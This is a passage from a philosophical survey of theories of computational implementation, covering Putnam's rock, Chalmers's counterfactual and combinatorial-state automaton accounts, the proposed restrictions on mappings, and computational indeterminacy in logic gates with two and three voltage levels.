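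An obvious complaint is that *a* is an artificial state, since the rock at 12:00 and the rock at 12:02 may have nothing in common that sets them apart from the rock at 12:01. Chalmers doesn't rely on this complaint, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. The lamp's "off" is also a very long list of arrangements of atoms, although those have darkness in common. He rejects another complaint, that the definitions of Putnam's states change over time, as a misreading. The times only pick out the maximal states. Given a full description of the rock in one of them, someone could classify it as *a* or *b* without knowing the time.

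### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects to the loosest reading of the transitions, on which "*a* leads to *b*" is true if *b* followed every time the rock happened to be in *a* during those seven minutes. He requires that if the system were in *a*, it would go into *b*, however it came to be in *a*. He compares this to a law of nature. If bodies attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

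The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it goes through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered maximal states that belong to none of the seven collections, so it would have been in neither *a* nor *b*. Likewise, a rock at temperature *T* in the evening cools instead of warming to *T*+1.

Putnam had anticipated something like this objection and argued that the rock's being in *a* does determine that *b* comes next. He reasoned that someone with unlimited mathematical ability could work out the rock's later states from its state at one moment, the laws of nature and the conditions at its boundary. But his calculation also uses the boundary conditions at later times. Chalmers considers this illegitimate because it builds in everything that will act on the rock during the minute in question. He says it is hardly more interesting than noting that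 if we fix the rock's state in the next minute, we fix its state in the next minute.

The proof also leaves out states that the automaton does not visit. If we add a state C to Putnam's automaton, with the rule that C leads to A, an automaton that starts in A still goes through ABABABA and never reaches C, so Putnam's method assigns no physical state to C. We could assign C a maximal state that the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to think that this state would lead to one in *a*. Chalmers argues that Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the list of states in one run, and not to the automaton. The automata with and without C have the same trace from A, so the trace does not determine which of them a system implements.

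Chalmers therefore changes the definition to require that every state of the automaton have some physical states that map to it. It must also be true for every row of the table that if the system were in a physical state that maps to the first formal state, this would cause it to enter one that maps to the next. Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't meet this definition. The lamp easily does, because all four rows of its table hold whether or not anyone presses the button.

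Putnam was suspicious of claims about what would have happened, such as the claim that if the system had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*. He objected that such claims depend on how similar various possible worlds are to ours, and that this similarity is even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his own requirement involves no such comparison, because it covers all, or perhaps nearly all, the situations in which the system is in *a*.

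Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the simple mapping account and thinks the causal requirement excludes genuine computations. When a person works through a Turing machine's program with pencil and paper, drawing the tape at each step, no drawing causes the next one. Yet this is about as clear a case of implementing a Turing machine as there could be. Schweizer also imagines someone who flips a coin before each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. If every flip lands heads, he says, the person has implemented the procedure, although no law ensured that they would.

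The pencil example is not very damaging if we count the person as part of the system. If an earlier drawing had been different, the person would have drawn the next one differently, which is the kind of dependence Chalmers asks for. The coin is a better example because that dependence is missing. We might say that the person carried out the computation this once, by luck, but not that the person and the coin together are a machine for it. This would admit that a trace is enough for something we ordinarily call computing, and the disagreement would then be partly about whether a theory of mind needs a trace or a machine.

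### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a slightly different system overcomes both of his own objections. It needs a clock, a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that can be put in any of a number of states and stays there. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both, and suggests patterns of radioactive decay as clocks and marks on a rock as dials.

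An example is the automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A and C leads to A. We write [3, 2] for the physical state in which the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 2. On the actual run the dial is at 1, so we map [1, 1] to A and the states that follow it to B, A, B and so on. This leaves out C, so we also use the run with the dial in its other position, 2. We map the first state of that run, [1, 2], to C and the states that follow it to A, B, A and so on.

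| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | B |

The clock advances while the dial stays fixed, so each entry leads to the one below it. Every A has a B below it, and every B and the only C have an A below them. The physical counterpart of A is now the list [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [2, 2], [4, 2] and so on, and from any state on that list the system would go to a counterpart of B. Clouds don't change this, because the clock runs regardless. The mapping also accounts for C, which the system never enters on this run. If the dial had started at 2, the system would have begun in C and gone on to A.

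The bottom row is a problem because we haven't described what follows the clock's last state. Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more positions on the dial, but the method is otherwise the same. So every system with a clock and a dial of this kind implements every automaton without inputs. This result covers fewer systems than Putnam's theorem, but it holds under the stricter definition, so the requirement about what would have happened no longer prevents triviality.

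Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton can lead to only one next state, so its states form a line that ends in a loop, or a few such lines that may join up. A clock and a dial already have that much structure. A person has more, because they would have gone through a different sequence of states if the world had been slightly different. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could repeat the person's actual sequence, but Chalmers denies that it would be a cognitive system.

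One objection is that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed can have a mind without inputs or outputs. Chalmers replies that the inputs are still there further in, since stimulating the person's visual cortex would change their internal state in complicated ways. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a harder problem. Blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, and so perhaps what it computes, but it is hard to believe that this changes what the system is experiencing now. Maudlin takes this as a reason to deny that computation is the basis of the mind. Chalmers says only that the argument needs separate treatment.

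### The machine that always outputs zero

Putnam knew that inputs and outputs would limit his theorem, because we can't choose what counts as an input or an output as freely as we can group a rock's internal states. He therefore made the weaker claim that a system with the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton with that input-output behaviour. The proof is nearly the same. We let the system run and map each of its successive states to the state that the automaton would have reached by then, given the inputs so far.

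Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" On his argument, any system with the right behaviour has every functional organisation that could produce it, so its inner organisation can't distinguish one mind from another.

Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, explains that if an input is just whatever plays a certain role, we can treat inputs like internal states, and nearly every object again implements every automaton. If inputs and outputs must involve particular physical organs, a rock doesn't qualify, but then it differs from a person only in lacking eyes and limbs. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the general threat that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or amount to descriptions of behaviour. Shagrir adds that if Putnam's original theorem is true, a person's brain also implements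 every automaton, so the person should have all possible minds at once.

Chalmers objects that Putnam has again considered only what happened on one run. The system responded properly to the inputs it received, but nothing ensures that it would have responded properly to others. A clock and a dial don't solve this problem. After one second the clock is at 2 whether or not anyone has pressed a button, but the parity machine should be in Odd after a press and in Even otherwise, so clock state 2 would have to represent both Odd and Even, which it can't.

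What Chalmers calls an input memory solves this problem too. This is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list. To find the formal state that corresponds to a list, we feed the list into the automaton and see which state it ends in. For the parity machine, the list 1, 0, 1 corresponds to Even. If the next input is a 1, the list becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, which corresponds to Odd, as it should. If the next input is a 0, the list becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which corresponds to Even. Each input sequence produces its own list, so the mapping never has to assign two formal states to one physical state. As before, a dial handles any states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state.

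So every system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system, including its behaviour for inputs it never receives. Few systems behave like a person, so we no longer have to worry that rocks have minds. But the result is still very odd. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever its input with one that receives a number and calculates exhaustively whether it is prime. The second machine outputs 0 at every step of the calculation, and 0 at the end whether or not the number is prime. The two machines have the same input-output behaviour, so if we give the simple one a dial and an input memory, it implements the prime tester.

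Suppose the input is 7, followed by a series of blanks while the prime tester works. The simple machine's list grows from "7" to "7, blank" and then "7, blank, blank". We map these lists to the states in which the prime tester receives 7, tries to divide it by 2 and tries to divide it by 3. If the input had been 9, the lists would have begun with 9, and one of them would have mapped to the state in which the prime tester finds that 3 divides 9. Every conditional in the definition holds, although the simple machine never divides anything.

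The minimisation argument showed that whatever implements this prime tester also implements the machine that only outputs 0. With an input memory, the reverse holds too. Together, these results mean that an automaton's inner states do very little to restrict which systems implement it. In Chalmers's example, two people who would behave alike in every circumstance implement the same automata as long as each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in their pocket. A functionalist who relies on finite-state automata must then say that the two are mentally alike. It would be strange if this functionalism avoided behaviourism only because most people don't carry a camera and a dial.

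The result may also extend to a giant lookup table, which lists an output for every possible series of inputs. Any table in our world would be finite, so it would fail once the series of inputs grew longer than any it lists. Chalmers is unsure whether this disqualifies it, since a human with a finite lifetime may have the same limit. He is already troubled by the implication that an infinite table would be as conscious as we are.

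Chalmers considers disqualifying the list of inputs because it has no effect on what the machine does, but he notes that the same rule might exclude a machine that really does test for primes, since the prime tester's calculation has no effect on its output either. He leaves the option open and relies instead on combinatorial-state automata, whose separate parts are much harder to match with a list.

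## Restrictions on the mapping, tested one by one

A rock with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and a machine that only outputs 0 implements a prime tester if it also keeps a list of its inputs. Most philosophers conclude that the definition of implementation is still too loose, and have proposed many further restrictions on the mapping. A good restriction would exclude these cases and still admit a laptop that is surely running a text editor.

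### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers replaces FSAs with combinatorial-state automata (CSAs). A CSA's state is a list of components, each with a finite number of possible values. A component's next value may depend on the whole list and on the input.

The counter modulo 4 becomes a CSA if we write the count in binary. Its state is [*h*, *l*], where *h* is the high digit and *l* the low one. The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 are [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. An input of 0 changes nothing. An input of 1 always flips *l*, and also flips *h* if *l* was 1.

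To implement a CSA, a system needs a distinct physical region for each component. Let *s*ⱼ be the physical state of region *j*, and let *f*ⱼ map the states of that region to the values of component *j*. Physics produces the state Φⱼ in region *j* after one step, and *T*ⱼ is the rule for component *j*. The system implements the CSA if

*f*ⱼ(Φⱼ(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *i*)) = *T*ⱼ(*f*₁(*s*₁), …, *f*ₙ(*s*ₙ), *g*(*i*))

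for every component, every input and every combination of values. Any outputs have to match as well. This is the equation from the simple mapping account, applied to each part separately.

The definition is much stricter than the one for FSAs because it covers every combination of states. Suppose the counter receives a 1 at every step, and we try to implement it on a rock that contains two clocks. We use one clock for *l*, labelling its positions 0, 1, 0, 1, and the other for *h*, labelling its positions 0, 0, 1, 1. If the clocks start together, they go through [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1], as they should. But we could also have started the *h* clock at its first position and the *l* clock at its second. That state is [0, 1], so *h* should become 1, but the *h* clock moves to its second position, which we labelled 0. Changing the labels doesn't help, because the *h* clock goes from its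 first position to its second whatever the other clock shows, while the counter's high digit must sometimes change and sometimes stay the same. Adding dials doesn't help either, because it gives each clock more positions without connecting it to the other clock.

A laptop has such connections. It keeps its bits in separate cells, and its wiring makes the next state of one cell depend on the states of others. (Researchers who look for algorithms in neural networks use a related test, causal abstraction, in which they change a part and check that the effects match those in the algorithm.)

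Without the rule about distinct regions, or one like it, CSAs would be no harder to implement than FSAs. A four-position rotary switch that advances one position on each 1 implements the counter as an FSA. Without the rule, it would implement the CSA too, because we could define "*h* is 1" as "the switch is at 2 or 3" and "*l* is 1" as "the switch is at 1 or 3". Chalmers shows that this trick works for any CSA.

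Chalmers also tries to defeat his own definition with an input memory. Giving each region its own list of inputs fails for the same reason as the two clocks. The attempt succeeds if every region records the input and the states of all the regions at every step, because each record then determines the value its region should have. But with three regions the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. A CSA complex enough for a mind would have far more than three components, and a false implementation of it would fill the universe in what corresponds to a fraction of a second of brain activity. Such systems are therefore logically possible but almost certainly not physically possible. Chalmers would still like to exclude them, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, but he leaves the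 details open.

### Sprevak's objections to CSAs

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, doubts that CSAs are general enough. Chalmers claims that we can translate any other formalism into a CSA. For a Turing machine, the CSA would list the state of the head and the symbol on each square of the tape. Sprevak accepts that the translation computes the same function but denies that it works in the same way. A Turing machine keeps its control (the head) apart from its data (the tape), and the head has to pass over all the squares in between to get from square 1 to square 15,000. In a CSA, head and tape are entries in one list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. We could mark some entries as control and others as data, but quantum computers and many models in cognitive science divide their work differently, and each would need its own markings.

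If this objection is right, a system that implements the CSA translation of a program may still not work the way the program does, so CSAs would supply only part of the answer for each kind of machine. The objection gives no reason to count the rock as an implementation again.

Sprevak also asks what a mapping is. If it relates a physical object to a mathematical one, anyone who believes in implementation seems committed to the existence of mathematical objects. If mappings depend on minds, so does implementation. Chalmers keeps representation out of his theory because it is poorly understood, and Sprevak thinks the same standard might count against mappings. The point is fair, but it also applies to measurement and other uses of mathematics in science, which philosophers don't usually regard as trivial for that reason.

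The remaining objection is that combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) do not stop the triviality arguments. We can encode any list of values as a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes, so that [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Every CSA is therefore equivalent to a finite-state automaton (FSA) with the same states and transitions, relabeled. The only difference is the rule that each component of a CSA's state must map to a distinct region of the physical system. Sprevak argues that this rule is both too strict and too lax.

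This restriction looks too strict because real devices sometimes keep several values in one place. Radio signals at different frequencies pass through the same space, and some early computers stored data as pulses travelling along a tube of mercury. A laptop's operating system may also move a value from one part of memory to another while the program treats it as staying in place. Chalmers raised the laptop case himself and suggested handling it in two stages. The laptop implements, region by region, a more complicated CSA that includes a record of where each value is, and a mathematical mapping then relates that CSA to the simpler one. The same approach should work for the mercury tube if we treat successive segments of it as the components. It is less clear how to handle the radio signals, which all share the same regions at once.

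To show that the rule is too lax, Sprevak divides a rock into adjacent regions. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any FSA we like. He treats the borders between regions as the inputs and outputs through which these FSAs affect one another, and concludes that the whole rock implements any CSA. He says the result is not hard to extend to what the rock would have done in other circumstances, but he does not do so. The two clocks suggest that the extension is hard. Every region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the others, and a system that does this by recording everything soon becomes impossibly large. The objection that the rule is too strict is therefore better supported than the objection that it is too lax.

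Sprevak agrees with Chalmers that separate elements of a computation need independent physical components. He would explain independence by what the components represent rather than by where they are.

### Natural states

Another approach restricts how we may group physical states, without changing the automaton. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, attributes it to Peter Godfrey-Smith, Matthias Scheutz and Jack Copeland, who require that formal states correspond to natural physical states, not gerrymandered ones. A gerrymandered state is a collection of physical states that have nothing in common except being grouped together.

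The clock and dial fail this test for most automata, because only the automaton gives a reason to group together the positions that count as A. The desk lamp passes because its "off" states are all dark. The restriction is also compatible with multiple realisability, because it applies within one system at a time, so the lamp's "off" need not resemble a coin's "heads".

Chalmers doubted that any objective distinction could separate natural groupings from unnatural ones. Sprevak points out that even respectable physical quantities group very different arrangements together, since two objects with the same net charge may have little else in common. A computer's states are more mixed still, because the same value can be one kind of signal in one component and another kind elsewhere. Charge can be defended as natural because it appears in the laws of physics. The contents of a spreadsheet cell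 do not, so a restriction based on those laws would rule out computation in laptops as well as in rocks. According to Rescorla, Chalmers has since tentatively agreed that a naturalness restriction is attractive, but this does not define which groupings are natural.

Requiring a uniform mechanism would not replace the naturalness requirement here, because the clock's ticking already causes every transition in the clock-and-dial table.

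### Transitions that survive noise

*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) requires the mapping to be stable. It starts from the same commuting square, but each abstract state now corresponds to a region in the space of the system's possible physical states, which Dehghani calls a basin. Any two basins must be more than 2ε apart, where ε is the uncertainty in the physical state. If the abstract rule takes one state to another, a system that starts in the first state's basin, or within ε of it, must reach the second state's basin with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small error allowance.

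Putnam's original rock fails because its physical states just before and just after 12:01 are almost identical, yet the first counts as *a* and the second as *b*, with no gap between the basins. A laptop passes because engineers design chips to leave such gaps. *Computation in Context* describes present-day circuits in which voltages near 0 count as low, voltages around 2 or 3 volts count as high, and voltages in between count as neither.

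Dehghani holds that these conditions rule out arbitrary labellings, but they don't seem to rule out the clock and dial. A digital clock's positions are well separated, and it ticks reliably despite noise. We can therefore let the basin for A consist of all the positions on A's list. Dehghani could require each basin to be in one piece. That would exclude the list but bring back the difficulty about laptops, whose states may also be scattered.

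For computation to be *autonomous*, Dehghani also requires the system's own state to select the next operation. The test case is a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes waves that steer later bounces, so the waves hold a fading record of the droplet's path. When experimenters shifted the bounces by half a cycle relative to the waves, the droplet retraced its path for a while, erasing the record. Dehghani counts this as physical memory with some of the operations of a computer, but not as autonomous computation, because the experimenters decided when to make the shift. The added condition doesn't exclude clocks either, since Dehghani notes that a controller that merely alternates between two operations would meet it.

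### What the system is for

The mechanistic account in Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) adds a condition about purpose. A computing system must be a mechanism, an organised set of parts, whose function is to turn some states into others according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences among the states, not on the material they occur in. A stomach fails this test because its function, breaking down food, depends on particular chemistry, and a rock fails because it has no function. A watch strapped to the rock has the function of keeping time, but not of testing for primes. A laptop passes because its makers and users give it the function of running programs.

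The account also explains how a system can make mistakes. A calculator that gives 13 for 8 + 4 has made a mistake, because its function is to add. On the simple mapping account, it perfectly implements some other function.

Critics can question the role of functions in Piccinini's mechanistic account. For Piccinini, a part has a function because it regularly contributes to the goals of organisms, such as survival. Suppose an object exactly like a laptop forms by chance on a lifeless planet. On this account it computes nothing, because it contributes to nobody's goals, even though its transistors behave just like those of an ordinary laptop. That may be acceptable for laptops, and a brain that formed by chance would at least start contributing to its own body's survival straight away. Dehghani objects instead that the mechanistic account lacks a concrete connection to a system's dynamics and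 so remains descriptive.

Piccinini and Neal Anderson later set out a robust mapping account in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Roughly, they require that the physical states already contain the information in the computational description, so that the mapping does not supply any. Putnam's mapping looks suspect by this standard, because Putnam, rather than anything in the rock, groups the third minute with the first. The input memory is a harder case. A list of inputs settles which state a prime tester would be in, so in one sense it contains all the information about that state, although the memory does not do the work of getting from the list to the answer.

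### The waterfall that plays chess

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, uses this work as the test. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Someone encodes a chess position in the state of the water at the top, lets it fall, and reads a move from its state at the bottom. Water has so many possible states that some encoding will give an excellent move for every position.

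Aaronson asks whether the waterfall would help anyone play chess. The player would need one procedure for turning positions into states of water and another for turning states of water into moves. Falling water doesn't favour good moves over bad ones, so these procedures would have to find the good moves. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. If so, the procedures compute the moves and the water contributes nothing. A laptop, by contrast, computes the moves itself. Translating the signals to its screen into moves is easy, and it is no harder when the program plays like a grandmaster than when it plays like a beginner.

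A limit on complexity handles the clock and dial well. We filled in their table by running the automaton ourselves, which takes more work for some automata than for others. For one that only alternates between A and B, the rule "odd positions are A, even positions are B" is a complete mapping. The limit would allow it, and few people would object to the claim that a clock alternates. For the machine that outputs 0 and keeps a list, the mapping to the prime tester has to divide 7 by 2 and by 3, so the limit excludes it for doing the prime tester's computation.

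Mappings range gradually from easy to hard, and no clear point marks where a mapping starts to do too much of the computation itself. If we measure a mapping by the length of its description, the result also depends on the language of the description. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, is defined only up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) notes. A restriction could also require a mapping to be easy to find rather than short. A laptop can play chess on encrypted positions without ever decrypting them. With the key, the mapping from its signals to moves is short, but nobody without the key could realistically find it. The laptop is presumably still playing chess, so it is better to require that a mapping be short than that it be easy to find.

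Choi uses description length for another purpose, to measure intelligence. The measure is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. A rock scores about zero because its responses, such as changes in temperature, are almost entirely predictable from one another. We have to assume what the rock's outputs are before we can apply this measure, so we can't use it to decide which mappings to allow.

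Aaronson's test works best for questions about what we can get out of a system, and is less obviously right for minds. If a brain process is enough for pain, it would be surprising if the pain depended on how easily someone else could decode that process.

### No computation without representation

Supporters of semantic accounts, among them Shagrir and Sprevak, hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. The positions of a dial on a rock normally represent nothing, so this restriction excludes the rock. An input memory arguably represents the inputs it has received, but none of its entries represents the fact that 3 divides 9, as a prime tester's state might. The laptop's states represent numbers, words and pictures, at least to its users.

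Rescorla gives an example that supports requiring representation for some computations. Two machines are physically identical, but one belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other to a society that uses base 13. Each machine receives the numerals 115 and 20 and produces 15. In base 10 this is the correct remainder, since 115 divided by 20 leaves 15. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, which leave a remainder of 5, while "15" stands for 18. So only the first machine computes remainders. One can reply that the real computation is the operation on *numerals*, which both machines perform. Rescorla answers that the instructions in computer science textbooks are about numbers, and that philosophers would need an excellent argument to revise them.

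He denies that *all* computation involves representation. An ordinary lift can follow a machine table, and most philosophers would say its states represent nothing. A more serious worry is that computationalists want to explain minds by computation, so they can't also explain computation by representation if representation depends on minds. They would first need an account of how brain states come to represent things without anyone to interpret them.

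### Implementation as accurate description

Rescorla holds that a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it. His example is an architect who orders a lift. Her model has four states, which specify whether the door is open and whether the lift is on the first or second floor, and a table of what each of four buttons does. The engineer installs a box that has the right buttons and a working door but can't move. Instead, it has a red light that is on when the lift should be on the first floor and off when it should be on the second, so pressing the button to go up turns the light off. The engineer argues that the box has exactly the causal structure of her model. On Rescorla's account, the box still doesn't implement the model, because the model describes a lift that moves between floors.

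Rescorla thinks the architect is right because her model describes something that travels between floors. Neither the box nor Searle's wall does that, whatever the wall's molecules are doing. He cites similar models from engineering, such as a robot car's program whose states include waiting at an intersection. A laptop implements many models in this sense, but it does not literally implement a Turing machine with endless tape, because its memory is finite.

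Some models specify only which states follow which. Rescorla accepts that having the right causal structure is roughly enough to implement these models. His view therefore doesn't exclude the rock with a clock and a dial from implementing one, unless we add one of the other restrictions, which he is happy to do. Requiring accurate description helps least with models of this kind, and functionalists' models of the mind are largely of this kind, so his view is of limited use to them.

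Rescorla admits that he has not explained what makes a model describe one thing and not another, but he thinks this is harmless. We can't give a non-circular definition of following a recipe either, and biologists study viruses without a reductive definition of "virus".

### Computation relative to a labelling

*Computation in Context* accepts the triviality theorem but denies that it matters. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that if we hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they can't answer until they know what to count. We can count the pile as fifty-two cards or one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we ask for the number of cards, fifty-two is right and fifty-one is wrong.

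On this view, implementation is a relation between a system, a computation and a labelling scheme, which groups the system's microscopic states and assigns a value to each group. The rock implements every automaton, but under a different scheme for each. Scientists choose schemes to suit the system they study. A scheme for the visual system refers to neurons and their firing rates, and a rock has neither, so it computes nothing under that scheme. A fixed scheme also allows predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if a robot implements a certain route-finding program under the scheme, we can predict which way it will go.

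The clock and dial therefore still count as an implementation, though one that no scientist has any reason to care about, and so does the laptop. But a scheme suited to chips may not apply to brains, in which case brains don't compute relative to that scheme, and two scientists who use different schemes may misunderstand each other. *Computation in Context* accepts this as unavoidable, which is reasonable where the aim is to explain how a system behaves. This approach doesn't help a computationalist who thinks that the right computation is enough for a mind, because the rock performs that computation under some scheme, and a scheme can be useless to scientists without this showing that the rock lacks a mind.

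### Where an observer comes in

Several of these restrictions concern only the system and the mapping. No one's purposes determine whether a rock has separate regions that affect one another in the right way, how far apart two basins are, or how much work a mapping requires. People may have to decide how much noise or work to tolerate, but the amounts themselves are measurable facts. Naturalness belongs in this group only if nature itself favours some groupings. If "natural" means "convenient for physicists", it depends on physicists' purposes.

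Functions and representations may or may not depend on an observer. A laptop has its function, and its numerals have their meaning, because of how people use it. If a heart's function comes from its contribution to survival, that function doesn't depend on an observer, and the same might be true of what a frog's brain state represents about a fly.

Rescorla brings people in earlier, when a model gets its meaning. A model describes something only because scientists use it to, just as the words "add salt" are an instruction only because people speak English. Given what the words mean, whether the cook added salt is a matter of fact. Interests play a similar role in *Computation in Context*. They determine which labelling is used, and the system's behaviour then determines whether the model fits.

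Chalmers gives observers only a weak role. They choose which of a system's many automata to talk about, but their choice doesn't make it true that the system implements them. Sprevak explains why computationalists can't accept a much larger role for observers. If a brain performs a computation only because of someone's beliefs or interests, then explaining the mind by computation explains it by other mental states. Computer scientists can accept this dependence because every laptop has a designer and a user. A brain has neither, unless we count the person whose brain it is, and that person's mind is what the computation was supposed to explain.

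## One device, two computations: indeterminacy and what it means for minds

A mapping can be short, causal and reliable, and another mapping of the same device can be just as good. The clock and dial needed a mapping contrived for the purpose, but an ordinary logic gate performs two different computations under two mappings that nobody would call contrived. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy.

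### A gate that is both AND and OR

A logic gate turns two input voltages into one output voltage. Suppose each voltage is either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
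| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR. Both mappings cover every input, and both group the device's states as naturally as voltages can be grouped.

In a larger circuit, the output of one gate is the input of the next, so we have to use the same labels throughout. If we swap the labels on every wire, each AND gate becomes an OR gate and each OR gate an AND gate, which gives the whole circuit a second reading. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use this gate in *From Maps to Metabolism* to argue that computation depends on an observer. They grant that a system has fewer consistent readings as it grows more complex, but say the choice of label still matters for those that remain.

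A computationalist can reply that the AND and OR readings describe the same pattern. In both, the device outputs one of its two values only if both inputs have that value. The readings differ only in which value we call 1. If minds depend only on this pattern, swapping the labels makes no difference to them.

### Gates with three levels

The reply fails for a device that Shagrir describes, whose voltages we can group in different ways. Its gates distinguish a low level L (0 to 3 volts), a middle level M (4 to 6) and a high level H (7 to 10). Gate P outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. Gate Q outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise.

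| Inputs | Gate P | Gate Q |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | M |
| H, M | M | H |
| H, L | M | H |
| M, M | M | M |
| M, L | M | M |
| L, L | L | L |

Let H be 1, and let M and L both be 0. Then P is an AND gate, and Q is an XOR gate, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. If we send the same two inputs to both gates, the gates together add them. With H on both wires, P gives H and Q gives M, which we read as 10, the binary for two and the sum of 1 and 1.

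Now let H and M both be 1 and L be 0. P and Q then each give 1 unless both inputs are 0, so the adder has become a pair of OR gates. An XOR gate gives 1 in two of its four cases and an OR gate in three. Swapping labels could not have made this change, because renaming the values can't turn an even split into an uneven one.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. One concerns how we group physical states and match the groups to abstract states, and the other concerns how we interpret those abstract states.

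Shagrir claims much less than Putnam did about the rock, since only some systems have this feature and they implement a few automata, not all of them. But each grouping satisfies the requirements that excluded the rock. Shagrir argues that with enough gates of this sort, engineers could build a machine that implements any automaton they choose and also a different one with the same number of gates and amount of memory. He reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the differences between gates have almost no chance of cancelling out in a circuit with five or more such gates.

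### Four ways to respond

*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, by the philosopher Frances Egan, describes a system that moves an arm if either or both of two sensors are stimulated. The wiring seems to make that system an OR gate, even if its voltages alone would allow other interpretations. Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds the mechanistic account, similarly looks at how a system's inputs and outputs interact with its surroundings, such as a keyboard and a display, or sense organs and muscles.

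Shagrir replies that this only moves the ambiguity outwards. If M makes the arm move a little and H makes it move a lot, we can group small movements either with stillness or with large movements. We could rule this out by specifying the arm's movements physically, but then a robot with a metal arm might never perform the same computation as a person. The wider system does settle which computation is performed in many practical cases. But relying on it is a serious problem for computationalists, because a mind would then require certain connections to the world as well as the right automaton.

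Shagrir's own answer is that which computation a device performs depends on its content, that is, on what its states stand for. He imagines a sensor in which L and M both stand for apples and H stands for oranges. The grouping that puts L and M together then gives its computation. If we move the sensor to surroundings where M stands for oranges, its computation changes, although its voltages stay the same. To support this view, he returns to the adder. Suppose two people add numbers, one on the device above and the other on a machine that can only be read as an adder. We would say that the two machines perform the same computation, and would ignore that the first can also be read as a pair of OR gates. Shagrir argues that nothing internal can explain why we favor the adder reading, because the internal physics supports both.

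This is a convincing account of how we classify the machines we use. But as Shagrir himself points out, computationalists have a reply. He holds that *implementing* an automaton doesn't involve content, so they can say that implementing the right one is enough for a mind, whether or not anyone would classify the system by it. They must then accept every automaton the system implements.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst proposes instead that only the structure common to all the labellings counts. On this view the two-level gate computes neither AND nor OR, only the pattern they share. That fits the computationalist's reply about labels. For the three-level gates, the corresponding proposal is to count only the full three-level table, from which both groupings follow. Shagrir calls this ad hoc. If only a system's fullest description determined whether it had a mind, people would turn out not to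 have minds if some of their neurons had three stable levels instead of two. One could answer that the richer automaton might also suffice for a mind, but that would need an argument.

The remaining response is to accept that the device performs several computations at once. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf hold that a system's dynamics usually don't determine which function it computes, and suggest that one neural structure might serve several cognitive functions this way. Neuroscientists may still have good reason to prefer one description. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods that confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a cognitive system.

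### Two minds in one machine

If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, a system that implements two such automata has two minds. Chalmers accepts this and isn't much troubled by it. He expects that a powerful enough computer running two AI programs might have two minds.

Those programs could occupy different parts of memory, but in Shagrir's machine the same voltages would belong to both minds at every moment. He also describes a gate that is AND under either grouping. It outputs H if both inputs are H, L if at least one is L, and M otherwise. When both inputs are M, the output is M, which is 0, 0 → 0 under one grouping and 1, 1 → 1 under the other. A machine built from such gates could run the same program twice at once, in two different states. For example, one mind might see a ball as wholly red while the other saw it as wholly blue.

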